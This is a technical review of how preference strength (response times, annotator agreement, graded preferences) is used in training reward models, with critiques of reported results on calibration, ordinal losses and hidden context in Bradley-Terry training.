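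The same property makes a misleading signal harmful. If the annotator had instead taken 12 seconds over the pair with a gap of 2 and 3 seconds over the pair with a gap of 0.5, the pull on the larger gap would be −1.13, and training would quickly shrink a gap that may have been right.

### Tests with simulated signals

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items whose true values they knew. Each run had 50 training comparisons, divided among five simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs. In the last column, choices and response times come from the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence.

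| Training | No noise | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, grouped by annotator | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all annotators in one group | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled response times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

With comparisons grouped by annotator, ResponseRank used 61 to 83% of the data to match the accuracy plain Bradley-Terry reached with all of it. Its reward gaps also tracked the true differences in value more closely.

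The other two rows are less encouraging than the paper suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the single-group version as slightly above the Bradley-Terry baseline, but in their table it is 4 to 6 points below. They also take the results with shuffled times as a sign of robustness, although accuracy is about 9 points below plain training. When annotators differed in speed, using response times without grouping was worse than ignoring the times.

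They also tried ResponseRank on four control tasks, using the reward model to train a controller and the task's true reward to measure how well it performed. In three tasks a simulated body runs, walks or swims, and in the fourth a car merges onto a highway. The preferences and their strengths for 4,000 training pairs came from the true reward. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the half-width of the 95% interval.

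| Task | Plain Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Highway merge | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

ResponseRank was ahead on three of the four tasks, but the intervals overlapped on all four. With noise added to the rewards, it stayed ahead on the merging task at every noise level but fell well behind on Walker2d at the two highest levels. Five runs per task is too few to conclude much, and exact strengths are the most favourable signal the method could have.

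### Which signals work on real comparisons?

MultiPref is a better test because people compared real responses, and the dataset records each annotator's grade and the time they spent. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, using one randomly chosen label per pair as the preference. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
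|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank with random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank with response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank with stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank with agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. A rough 95% interval for the gain is 1.7 to 4.3 points, so this is much firmer evidence than the single-run comparisons of margins and weights. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). MultiPref has only two grades of strength, so most groups contained two comparisons, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade. Response time did no better than a random order, and both scored about 5 points below plain training.

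The agreement score still depends partly on grades. It counts a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, then measures how strongly the four labels favor one response. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't try a value of 1, which would have shown whether agreement works without grades.

The ranking loss seems to matter as well as the extra information. Using the same agreement scores as targets in a soft-label loss gave a gain of only 0.5 points (p = 0.314). A soft-label version that also used the direction of all four labels scored 0.4 points below plain Bradley-Terry.

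On held-out MultiPref pairs, part of the improvement is unrelated to strength. The ranking loss gave 72.2% accuracy even with a random order, against 70.9% for plain Bradley-Terry training. Plain Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% after two passes through the data instead of three, so the third pass was overfitting, and the ranking loss apparently reduces that overfitting.

In further tests on agreement, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the scores of half the pairs, and the model then did worse than plain Bradley-Terry. Groups of two were much less sensitive to this noise than larger groups, but they also gained less from unshuffled scores.

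### What agreement costs

In this experiment, plain Bradley-Terry used one label per pair, while the agreement method used four. The money for 100 pairs with one label each would therefore pay for only about 25 pairs with four. The published results for smaller training sets allow a rough comparison at equal cost.

| Training | Share of pairs | Labels, relative to the first row | MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
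|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, three passes | 100% | 1.0 | 70.9% | 52.6 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, two passes | 100% | 1.0 | 74.2% | 51.1 |
| ResponseRank with agreement | 20% | 0.8 | 74.5% | 37.7 |
| ResponseRank with agreement | 30% | 1.2 | 75.0% | 41.2 |

On RewardBench 2, a plain Bradley-Terry model scores 11 points higher than a model that uses agreement between annotators as a measure of preference strength, even when the agreement model has 20% more labels. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the agreement model matches the plain one with about 30% fewer pairs, but those pairs need 2.8 times as many labels. On MultiPref's own test pairs, the agreement model does as well as the plain one or slightly better when both use the same number of labels.

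Most of the gap on RewardBench 2 comes from the size of the training set, since plain Bradley-Terry scores only 40.8 with 30% of the pairs. The smaller sets also meant fewer training steps. But buying more pairs won't always be the better use of money. Plain training scored 52.7 with 90% of the pairs and 52.6 with all of them, so additional pairs may have stopped helping. A project like HelpSteer2 already collects several labels per pair, so it can measure agreement at almost no extra cost.

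### Why response time might still help

Response time takes no extra effort to record, and psychologists and economists have good evidence that it reflects strength of preference in simpler choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) note in *Revealed strength of preference* that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues had people choose between money now and money later, and estimated how much each person discounted the future. Response times alone gave nearly the same estimates as the choices. *Time Will Tell* (2018) proves that if the noise in people's choices is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options outside the data.

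The drift-diffusion model links decision time to preference strength. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift toward the better option equal to d, the difference in value between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. With thresholds at 1 and −1, the chance of choosing the better option is σ(2d), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2d. The average decision time is tanh(d)/d.

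| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 4 to 8, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by half. Response time therefore adds the most information about pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

However, response time and win rate both depend on a single number in this model, so response time, like win rate, can make a trivial preference, such as a spelling correction, look strong. Agreement has the same problem.

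Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn the model into a loss. If Y is 1 or −1 depending on the choice and T is the decision time, the model implies that d equals the average of Y divided by the average of T. A simple loss would be (Y − d·t)², where t is an estimate of the average time for the pair. But t is hard to estimate, and any error in it distorts d. They therefore minimize

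(Y − (T − t)·d₀ − d·t)²

where d₀ is a first estimate of d from the choices alone. The terms containing t add up to −t(d − d₀), so errors in t do little harm when the first estimate is close. For linear reward functions, they prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when training also uses times.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of computer-generated images. Training with the loss recovered the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. But the response times were simulated: an existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times from them. The experiment shows that the loss works when its assumptions hold, but it didn't test whether real annotators' response times fit those assumptions.

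Response time is harder to interpret for text than for images because annotators have to read the text. In MultiPref, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length for the typical annotator, but only −0.05 to −0.08 with agreement, depending on the grouping. The recorded times also include the time spent grading and explaining the preference. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task that records only the time to choose could give a better signal. Tired or careless annotators could still distort that signal.

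### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues obtain the order of strengths by asking which of two preferences is stronger. They then use the weaker preference's reward gap as the margin for the stronger one:

L = −log σ(Δ(stronger) − stop[Δ(weaker)])

Here "stop" marks a stop-gradient, so training treats the weaker gap as a constant when calculating the update. Suppose the gaps are 1.5 and 1. The pull on the stronger pair is 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38. Without the stop-gradient, the pull on the weaker pair would be −0.38, and the model could keep lowering the loss by reversing its ranking of that pair. With the stop-gradient, each question trains the model only on the stronger preference.

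The margin rises as the model's own gaps widen, which made training unstable. Chittepu and colleagues therefore kept it between 0 and 10 and calculated it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The lower limit serves much the same purpose as ResponseRank's anchor. Without it, if the model ranked the weaker pair wrongly, with a gap of −2, the margin would also be −2 and would require very little of the stronger pair. The limit raises the margin to 0, which gives the plain loss.

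The formula works for a reward model, but all the experiments use DPO, where the reward gap comes from how training has changed the language model's probabilities for the two responses. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the questions:

- In random sampling, they pair preferences at random. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of its questions, and a preference stronger than only 10% is the stronger one in about 10%. Training therefore uses the strong preference about nine times as often, much as in a scaled loss.
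- In iterative sampling, they match every preference with the same number of weaker ones, so training uses all preferences equally often. This would be expensive with real annotators. For a preference stronger than only 5% of the others, finding two weaker ones would take about 40 questions.

All the strength labels came from language models. For the main experiment, the researchers used the scores that language models had given to responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, and treated a preference as stronger when the difference between its two responses' scores was larger. The table shows results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over six runs. The researchers used the reward model UltraRM to determine the win rates against plain DPO.

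| Training | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Scaled by the score difference | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling gave by far the best accuracy, but random sampling produced the best responses. Accuracy gives weak and strong preferences equal weight, and Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling ranked more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Random sampling looks like the better choice for training an assistant, although its lead over the ordinary margin is small and the 95% intervals for the two win rates overlap.

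The 8.8-point accuracy gain from iterative sampling probably doesn't come from strength information. When the researchers randomly reversed half the strength labels, making them meaningless, accuracy rose slightly, but win rates fell under both sampling schemes, so the labels did help win rates. The researchers attribute the accuracy gain to the large share of weak preferences in iterative sampling. This could explain the gain over random sampling, but not over plain DPO, which, like iterative sampling, uses every preference equally often.

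They also had GPT-4.1 compare preferences directly, using 5,000 preferences and random sampling. Its judgments matched the order implied by the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time, excluding ties. Accuracy was 63.0%, about the same as plain DPO's 62.8% and below the scaled loss's 64.0%. The win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary margin.

Extra training may explain some of that lead, because using two questions per preference meant nearly twice as many training steps as the other methods took. Doubling the other methods' steps on the full dataset did not remove the lead, but steps seem to matter more when data is scarce. In a test with 7,500 preferences, random sampling had a 77% win rate with four questions per preference, against 60% for the ordinary margin. With one question per preference, and so the same number of steps as the ordinary margin, random sampling had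 a 57% win rate.

No human annotators answered these questions, so it is unknown whether people would find them easier than grading or answer them more consistently. With two questions per preference, annotators would have to read four responses for each question, which is far more work than adding a grade to a choice they have already made.

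## Does strength information improve calibration?

Strength information can make reward gaps follow preference strength more closely, but there is little evidence that it makes predicted probabilities more accurate. The two are easy to confuse, because papers use "calibration" for at least three properties of a reward model:

- Its probabilities match observed frequencies. This is what calibration has meant so far, and the word keeps that meaning below.
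- Its reward gaps are proportional to preference strength. If one preference is twice as strong as another, its gap is twice as wide.
- Its scores have a fixed meaning. A score of 7 indicates a good response, whatever the prompt.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Doubling every score keeps the gaps proportional but makes the probabilities too extreme. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes neither the gaps nor the probabilities, but a 7 on that prompt is no longer equivalent to a 7 on other prompts. A well-calibrated model can also give a trivial preference a wide gap, as in the earlier spelling correction example.

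### How well calibrated is plain Bradley-Terry?

*RewardUQ* measured calibration for four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty. The researchers trained them on preference pairs without grades, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10. Smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50%, and their more confident predictions were slightly too confident.

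These figures probably overstate how well calibrated models from plain training usually are, because when the researchers chose learning rates and other settings, they first discarded any that gave an ECE above 0.05 on validation pairs. A low ECE is therefore possible without strength information, but other developers may not get one by default.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted the scores of the four responses to each question into probabilities of being the best response:

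P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, for example, give 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the exponentials, so negative scores would produce negative "probabilities". This is probably a notation error, but the results would mean little if the code had the same mistake.

More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence predicts correctness less well in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

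Some of the correlation follows from how ECE works. A model that is always certain which of the four responses is best has an ECE of half its error rate, which is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. The model with 90% accuracy looks much better calibrated than the one with 70%, even though both are always certain.

Neither study tested a loss that uses preference strength. In theory, some of these losses should make calibration worse. Plain Bradley-Terry training fits predicted probabilities to the observed preference frequencies, but adding a margin of 3 to the loss can lead the model to predict a 98% preference for a response that only 75% of labels favor.

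### Smaller errors or a smaller scale?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare plain Bradley-Terry with symmetric ordinal regression, a loss that uses preference strength, and claim a large improvement in calibration. For the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked wrongly, they measured how far the model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The average was 3.827 points for Bradley-Terry and 0.501 for ordinal regression, which is 87% lower. The largest errors were about 20 points for Bradley-Terry and 2.5 for ordinal regression. They conclude that the ordinal model makes mistakes only on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence.

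This conclusion doesn't follow, because a point means different things in the two models. Plain Bradley-Terry scores can keep spreading out as training continues, while the penalty on the cut-offs limits how far the ordinal model's scores spread. A stronger penalty gave slightly smaller scores, so the size of the ordinal model's errors partly depends on the penalty strength, which the researchers chose by hand.

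Dividing every score from the plain Bradley-Terry model by 7.64 would reduce the model's average error to 0.501 and its largest error to about 2.6, without changing how it ranks any pair. Both errors would then almost exactly match the ordinal model's. Most of the 87% reduction in error could therefore be due to a difference in scale.

The plain model looks overconfident. Its gaps are supposed to be the log-odds of winning, so an error of 3.827 means that it gave the correct response only about a 2% chance. A calibrated model is rarely wrong when the gap is wide. If its gaps were spread evenly over a wide range, its errors would average about 1.2 points, and it would be wrong about once in every 500 million pairs with a gap of 20. Repeated training is a likely cause, since the main experiments trained on the data eight times instead of the usual once.

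It is harder to say whether the ordinal model is well calibrated. Afsharrad and colleagues analysed only the pairs that each model got wrong, and a model that scores all responses almost equally would also make only tiny errors. Dividing each model's average score gap on the pairs it got wrong by its average gap on the pairs it got right would at least have removed the difference in scale.

The 282 errors reported for the ordinal model are also too few to match its benchmark results, which imply at least about 400. The appendix specifies the full RewardBench test set and doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear which version of the model the error sizes describe.

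### Can the model predict the grade?

Predicting the annotators' grades is a better test of whether a model has learned preference strength, because cut-offs can adapt to any scale of scores. Afsharrad and colleagues ran this test on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs. The ordinal model learned its cut-offs during training. For models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, the researchers froze the scores and fitted six cut-offs afterwards.

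The last row of the table shows the approximate result of predicting "about equal" for every pair, calculated from the distribution of HelpSteer2's grades.

| Model | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, cut-offs learned in training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.060 |
| Margin, cut-offs fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.181 |
| Soft-label, cut-offs fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.725 |
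| Scaled, cut-offs fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.667 |
| Always "about equal" | 21% | 55% | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The ordinal model clearly learned something about strength, since it came within one grade 17 percentage points more often than the constant guess. All three models with cut-offs fitted after training did worse than that guess. They are therefore too weak a baseline to support Afsharrad and colleagues' conclusion that fitting cut-offs afterwards can't recover what joint training learns.

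The scaled model's predictions seem to have been too extreme. It was off by three grades or more on 56% of the test pairs, which is hard to do without often predicting a strong preference where annotators saw little difference. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to pairs the models had already trained on five times. Models usually separate memorized pairs more cleanly than new ones, so cut-offs that suit the training pairs can fail on the test set. The margin model's exact accuracy fell from 29.2% on the training pairs to 16.1% on the test pairs. The researchers also didn't fit a scale factor, so the procedure couldn't correct score gaps that were too wide for the assumed amount of noise.

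The ordinal model overfitted too. It predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs, twice its rate on the test set. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the same method predicted the exact grade for about 55% of pairs and was within one grade for about 85%, so the result depends heavily on the dataset.

This comparison doesn't include plain Bradley-Terry. All four models used the grades in training, so we can't tell from the results how much of the ordinal model's ability comes from strength information. A plain model with well-fitted cut-offs might predict grades reasonably well, because pairs with strong grades also tend to have clearer winners.

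The model could still be well calibrated even though it predicts the exact grade only 30% of the time. With the cut-offs in the earlier worked example, the most likely grade at a gap of 1.5 has a probability of 35%, so a calibrated model would be right about 35% of the time at that gap. Testing calibration would require comparing the predicted probability of each grade with how often annotators chose it.

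### Measuring strength apart from accuracy

When the true values of the items are known, there is a more direct measure of whether gaps are proportional to strength. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) for this purpose. They take pairs of items, calculate the true and predicted gaps, drop the signs, and correlate the two sets of sizes:

PDC = correlation between |u(A) − u(B)| and |r(A) − r(B)|

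Here u is the true value and r is the model's score. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted gaps equal the true gaps times a constant, possibly plus another constant. A PDC of 0 means that the sizes of the predicted and true gaps have no linear relationship.

PDC differs from accuracy because it drops the signs. Suppose three responses have true values of 4, 1 and 0 on the log-odds scale. The table shows three invented models, and its last column gives the average difference between the predicted and true chance of winning.

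| Model's scores | Pairs ranked correctly | PDC | Average error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 10 points |
| −4, −1, 0 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 78 points |
| 4, 3, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.14 | 15 points |

The model with scores of −4, −1 and 0 ranks every pair backwards but has a perfect PDC because its gaps are the right sizes. The model with scores of 4, 3 and 0 ranks every pair correctly but gives the strong preference between the first two responses a narrow gap and the weak preference between the last two a wide one. PDC is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Its advantage over raw error sizes is that it stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

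In the earlier simulated tests, ResponseRank had a higher median PDC than plain Bradley-Terry in all three settings. Shuffling the response times lowered its PDC, so the improvement came from the strength signal and not just from the ranking loss. This is the clearest evidence that strength information can improve the proportions between gaps. But the simulation generated response times from the true gaps, so the signal was much better than the response times in MultiPref, which had almost no relationship with agreement.

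Real preference data has no known true values, so researchers can't calculate PDC exactly. They could correlate the gaps with held-out grades instead, but annotators use grades differently, and the distance from "slightly better" to "better" may not equal the distance from "better" to "much better".

### Scores with a fixed meaning

Strength grades compare two responses, so they can't give individual scores a fixed meaning. "Much better" can describe a good answer compared with a mediocre one, or a mediocre answer compared with a terrible one. The margin, scaled, soft-label and ordinal losses depend only on the gap between the two scores, so none of them fixes the level of the scores. A model needs information about single responses to learn what a score of 7 means.

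*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that gets this information from quality labels. It predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. It needs no new layer, because a language model already assigns a probability to each digit as the next token. The probabilities of the nine digits are rescaled to sum to 1.

The chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's distribution:

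P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen = s) × P(rejected < s), summed over the ratings s

Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to be rated 8 or 6, and the rejected response is equally likely to be rated 6 or 4. An 8 always wins and a 6 wins half the time, so the chosen response has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% chance of winning. The other 25% is a tie at 6. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the win probability, so a tie counts as a failure. To get a single score, the researchers use the average rating, which is 7 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one.

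Preference labels alone don't determine what a rating means. The loss pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even when both are mediocre. The researchers therefore labelled each response as good, normal or bad, mostly using AI, with some manual correction. A modified loss shifts probability towards ratings of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones.

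They measured calibration on RewardBench by adding up the probabilities within these three bands and comparing the totals with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen language model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| With quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The fall from 26.72% to 10.62% doesn't show an advantage over Bradley-Terry, because the baseline is a general language model with no reward training. Any competent preference training might have produced much of the improvement. The researchers also trained a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, whose pairwise accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks, but they left it out of the calibration table.

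The fall from 10.62% to 5.18% is more informative, since it comes from adding quality labels to the same kind of model. We would also expect a fall when a model is trained on the three categories that the test uses. The accuracies in the table seem to refer to those categories too, because the table gives 81.04% for the ordinal model, while its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench is 91.3%.

In another test, the researchers scored 100 responses that experts had picked as clearly good and 100 picked as clearly bad. The model without quality labels generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below. With the labels, the good responses scored 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This wider gap would be useful for rejecting poor answers with a fixed threshold, but the test included no middling responses, so it can't show whether a score of 5 means the same thing on every prompt.

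The extra labels had less effect on ranking. On role-play data, the ordinal model scored 64.3 overall, compared with 64.2 for a baseline that multiplies the loss by a weight for each grade, which the paper calls Bradley-Terry "w/ Margin". Adding quality labels raised the ordinal model's score to 65.4. On the general benchmarks, quality labels improved some results and lowered others. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%.

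### Would temperature scaling do as well?

Developers may not need strength information to correct overconfident probabilities. The simplest alternative is temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap by one number, T, after training:

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ / T)

T is chosen by minimizing the plain Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs, with the reward model fixed. A T above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. With a T of 3, a score gap of 6 is divided by 3 to give 2, and the predicted chance of winning falls from 99.8% to 88%. Dividing by a positive T doesn't change the order of the scores, so accuracy and PDC stay the same.

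In the PDC example, a T of 3 would correct the model with scores of 12, 3 and 0. No T could correct the model with scores of 4, 3 and 0, because its gaps have the wrong proportions. The best-fitting T for that model is about 1.5, which leaves an average error of 16 points, compared with 15 before scaling. The average error can rise slightly because T is chosen to minimize the loss instead. Temperature scaling therefore works well when all the gaps are too wide by a similar factor. If a model is overconfident about formatting and underconfident about facts, a single T can't correct both, and strength information might help by changing the relative sizes of the gaps.

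The existing results don't settle which problem is more common in reward models. The comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues comes close to the right test, but they fitted only cut-offs, on training pairs, and measured predicted grades instead of calibration. Their error sizes are consistent with a simple difference in scale, since dividing by a single number brings both the average and the largest error into line, but these two figures aren't enough to show that the full distributions match.

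Thies and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from outside language models. They compared methods for predicting how people would rank films and political parties. The method with the best calibration on pairs used Platt scaling, which fits a probability of σ(aΔ + b) to a classifier's output. For preferences, b should be zero, because swapping two responses must swap their probabilities. Platt scaling is then the same as temperature scaling, with a = 1/T. The method also trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, so Platt scaling may not explain its better calibration. When they combined its pairwise probabilities into full rankings, calibration was poor.

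Temperature scaling also depends on having suitable held-out labels. Each label should be one person's choice, but each pair doesn't need many votes, because the method estimates a single number, T, from all the pairs together. If developers use merged labels like HelpSteer2's, which hide minority votes and leave out many contested pairs, they will choose too low a T, and the model will still be overconfident about what an individual user prefers. The same would happen with RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly correct answer.

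A fair test would train plain Bradley-Terry and the strength-based losses on the same pairs, fit a separate temperature T for each model, and compare their ECE on individual votes. Each model would already have its best overall scale, so any remaining advantage for the strength-based losses would have to come from better relative sizes of the reward gaps.

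## What goes wrong when the context of a preference is left out?

Without context, a reward model can match the pooled votes exactly and still be wrong about what each group of users wants. It has to merge conflicting preferences into one score per response, and plain Bradley-Terry training bases that score on how often a response wins, not on how much people value it. Preference strength can correct part of the problem, but only if strength ratings are comparable between people.

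### Three kinds of context

The context of a preference can be any of three things:

- The user's circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.
- The criterion. An annotator asked for the more helpful response may choose detailed instructions for picking a lock, while one asked for the less harmful response may choose a refusal.
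- The alternatives. People may judge the same response by its accuracy next to one rival and by its tone next to another.

The reward model's input can include the user's circumstances or the criterion for judging the responses. The other responses in the comparison are harder to include, because a reward model normally scores each response separately.

### How the alternatives can produce a cycle

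Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose that people compare two items only on the features where they differ most. In their model,

P(A beats B) = σ(sum over the salient features of weight × (A's value − B's value))

If every feature is salient, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry with a weighted sum as the score. Here is an invented example with equal weights, in which people notice only the largest difference:

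| Response | Detail | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Warm | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The thorough and clear responses differ most in detail, so the thorough one wins by 3 points. The clear response beats the warm one by 3 on clarity, and the warm response beats the thorough one by 3 on warmth. Each preference holds 95% of the time, but together they form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Plain Bradley-Terry would give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Grading the strength of each preference wouldn't help, since all three are equally strong.

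Bower and Balzano found no cycles in 5,150 judgments about which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. But in 17 of 48 sets of three districts, the win rates broke a rule that Bradley-Terry implies. In one set, district A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, so A should have beaten C at least as often as it beat B, but it won only 70% of the time. With about 55 judgments per pair, chance could explain some of these cases. Their model predicted people's full rankings better than the ordinary version on six of seven test sets, but was no better at predicting comparisons of shoes.

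Pooled votes can also form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank a thorough, a clear and a warm response. The first group ranks them thorough, clear, warm; the second clear, warm, thorough; and the third warm, thorough, clear. Thorough then beats clear, clear beats warm, and warm beats thorough, each by two votes to one. Asking each person to make all three comparisons would show whether individuals' own preferences form a cycle or only the pooled votes do.

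### Ranking by win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, plain Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a method voting theorists call the Borda rule.

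The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z = average of P(y beats z) over the alternatives z

The right side is the observed win rate of response y. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

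The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs evenly, or weight the win rate by how often each opponent appears.

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the ranking can go wrong. "Utility" here means how much a person values a response.

| Response | Utility to users | Average utility | Average win rate |
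|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Response X has the highest average utility and beats both Y and Z with 60% of the vote. Bradley-Terry still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z with 90%. X would rank first if the data contained only X and Y, so adding Z, which hardly anyone wants, reverses the order of X and Y.

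Hidden context doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the win-rate order matches the order of average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The problem arises when some responses divide people more than others.

Win rates can also favour a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of users want a short answer, half want a long one, and everyone prefers a medium answer to the extreme they dislike. All three answers then win half their comparisons and get the same score. Halpern and colleagues report that supporters of the Borda rule say this property helps it find responses that few people strongly object to, while critics say it rewards blandness.

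*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model trained to predict the result of a simulated robot push. In each comparison, a judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened, so the real outcome was the hidden context. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated runs for that situation. Such an outcome can still win comparisons by resembling the real one more than its rival does, as the medium answer does.

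More comparisons didn't remove the error, because the loss is lowest at the distorted probabilities. A model trained on the same comparisons with a loss that included the judge's rule put almost no probability on such outcomes. However, developers rarely know the rule that human annotators follow, and Shi and colleagues tested only one model on one simulated task. The size of the error doesn't carry over to chat reward models, because they don't predict how often events occur. The cause does carry over, because a win rate measures only how often a response beats the ones it is compared with.

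### A minority with stronger preferences

The effect of strength is easiest to see with two responses. Suppose 60% of users favour A by a utility gap of 2, and 40% favour B by a gap of 4. B has the higher average utility, because 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 2. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, A's share of the votes is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 54%

The table shows what different kinds of training would learn from these users.

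| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | A ahead by 0.14 |
| Majority-vote labels | A wins every comparison |
| Votes weighted by each user's utility gap | B ahead by 0.46 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, with the user's group as input | A ahead by 2 for the first group, B ahead by 4 for the second |

Plain training favours A because the logistic function flattens out. Doubling a utility gap from 2 to 4 raises the chance of winning only from 88% to 98%, so the minority's stronger preference brings it few extra votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes this as the difference between averaging win probabilities and averaging utility gaps.

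Noisier choices would help. If the gaps were a tenth as large relative to the noise, A would get only 49% of the votes and plain training would favour B. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, so small gaps shift the share of votes nearly in proportion to their size.

Weighting the votes reverses the result, but it isn't the same as averaging utility. Weak preferences already split the votes more evenly, and the weights reduce their influence again. If 60% of users favoured A by 0.5 and 40% favoured B by 0.7, A would have slightly higher average utility, but the weighted votes would still favour B.

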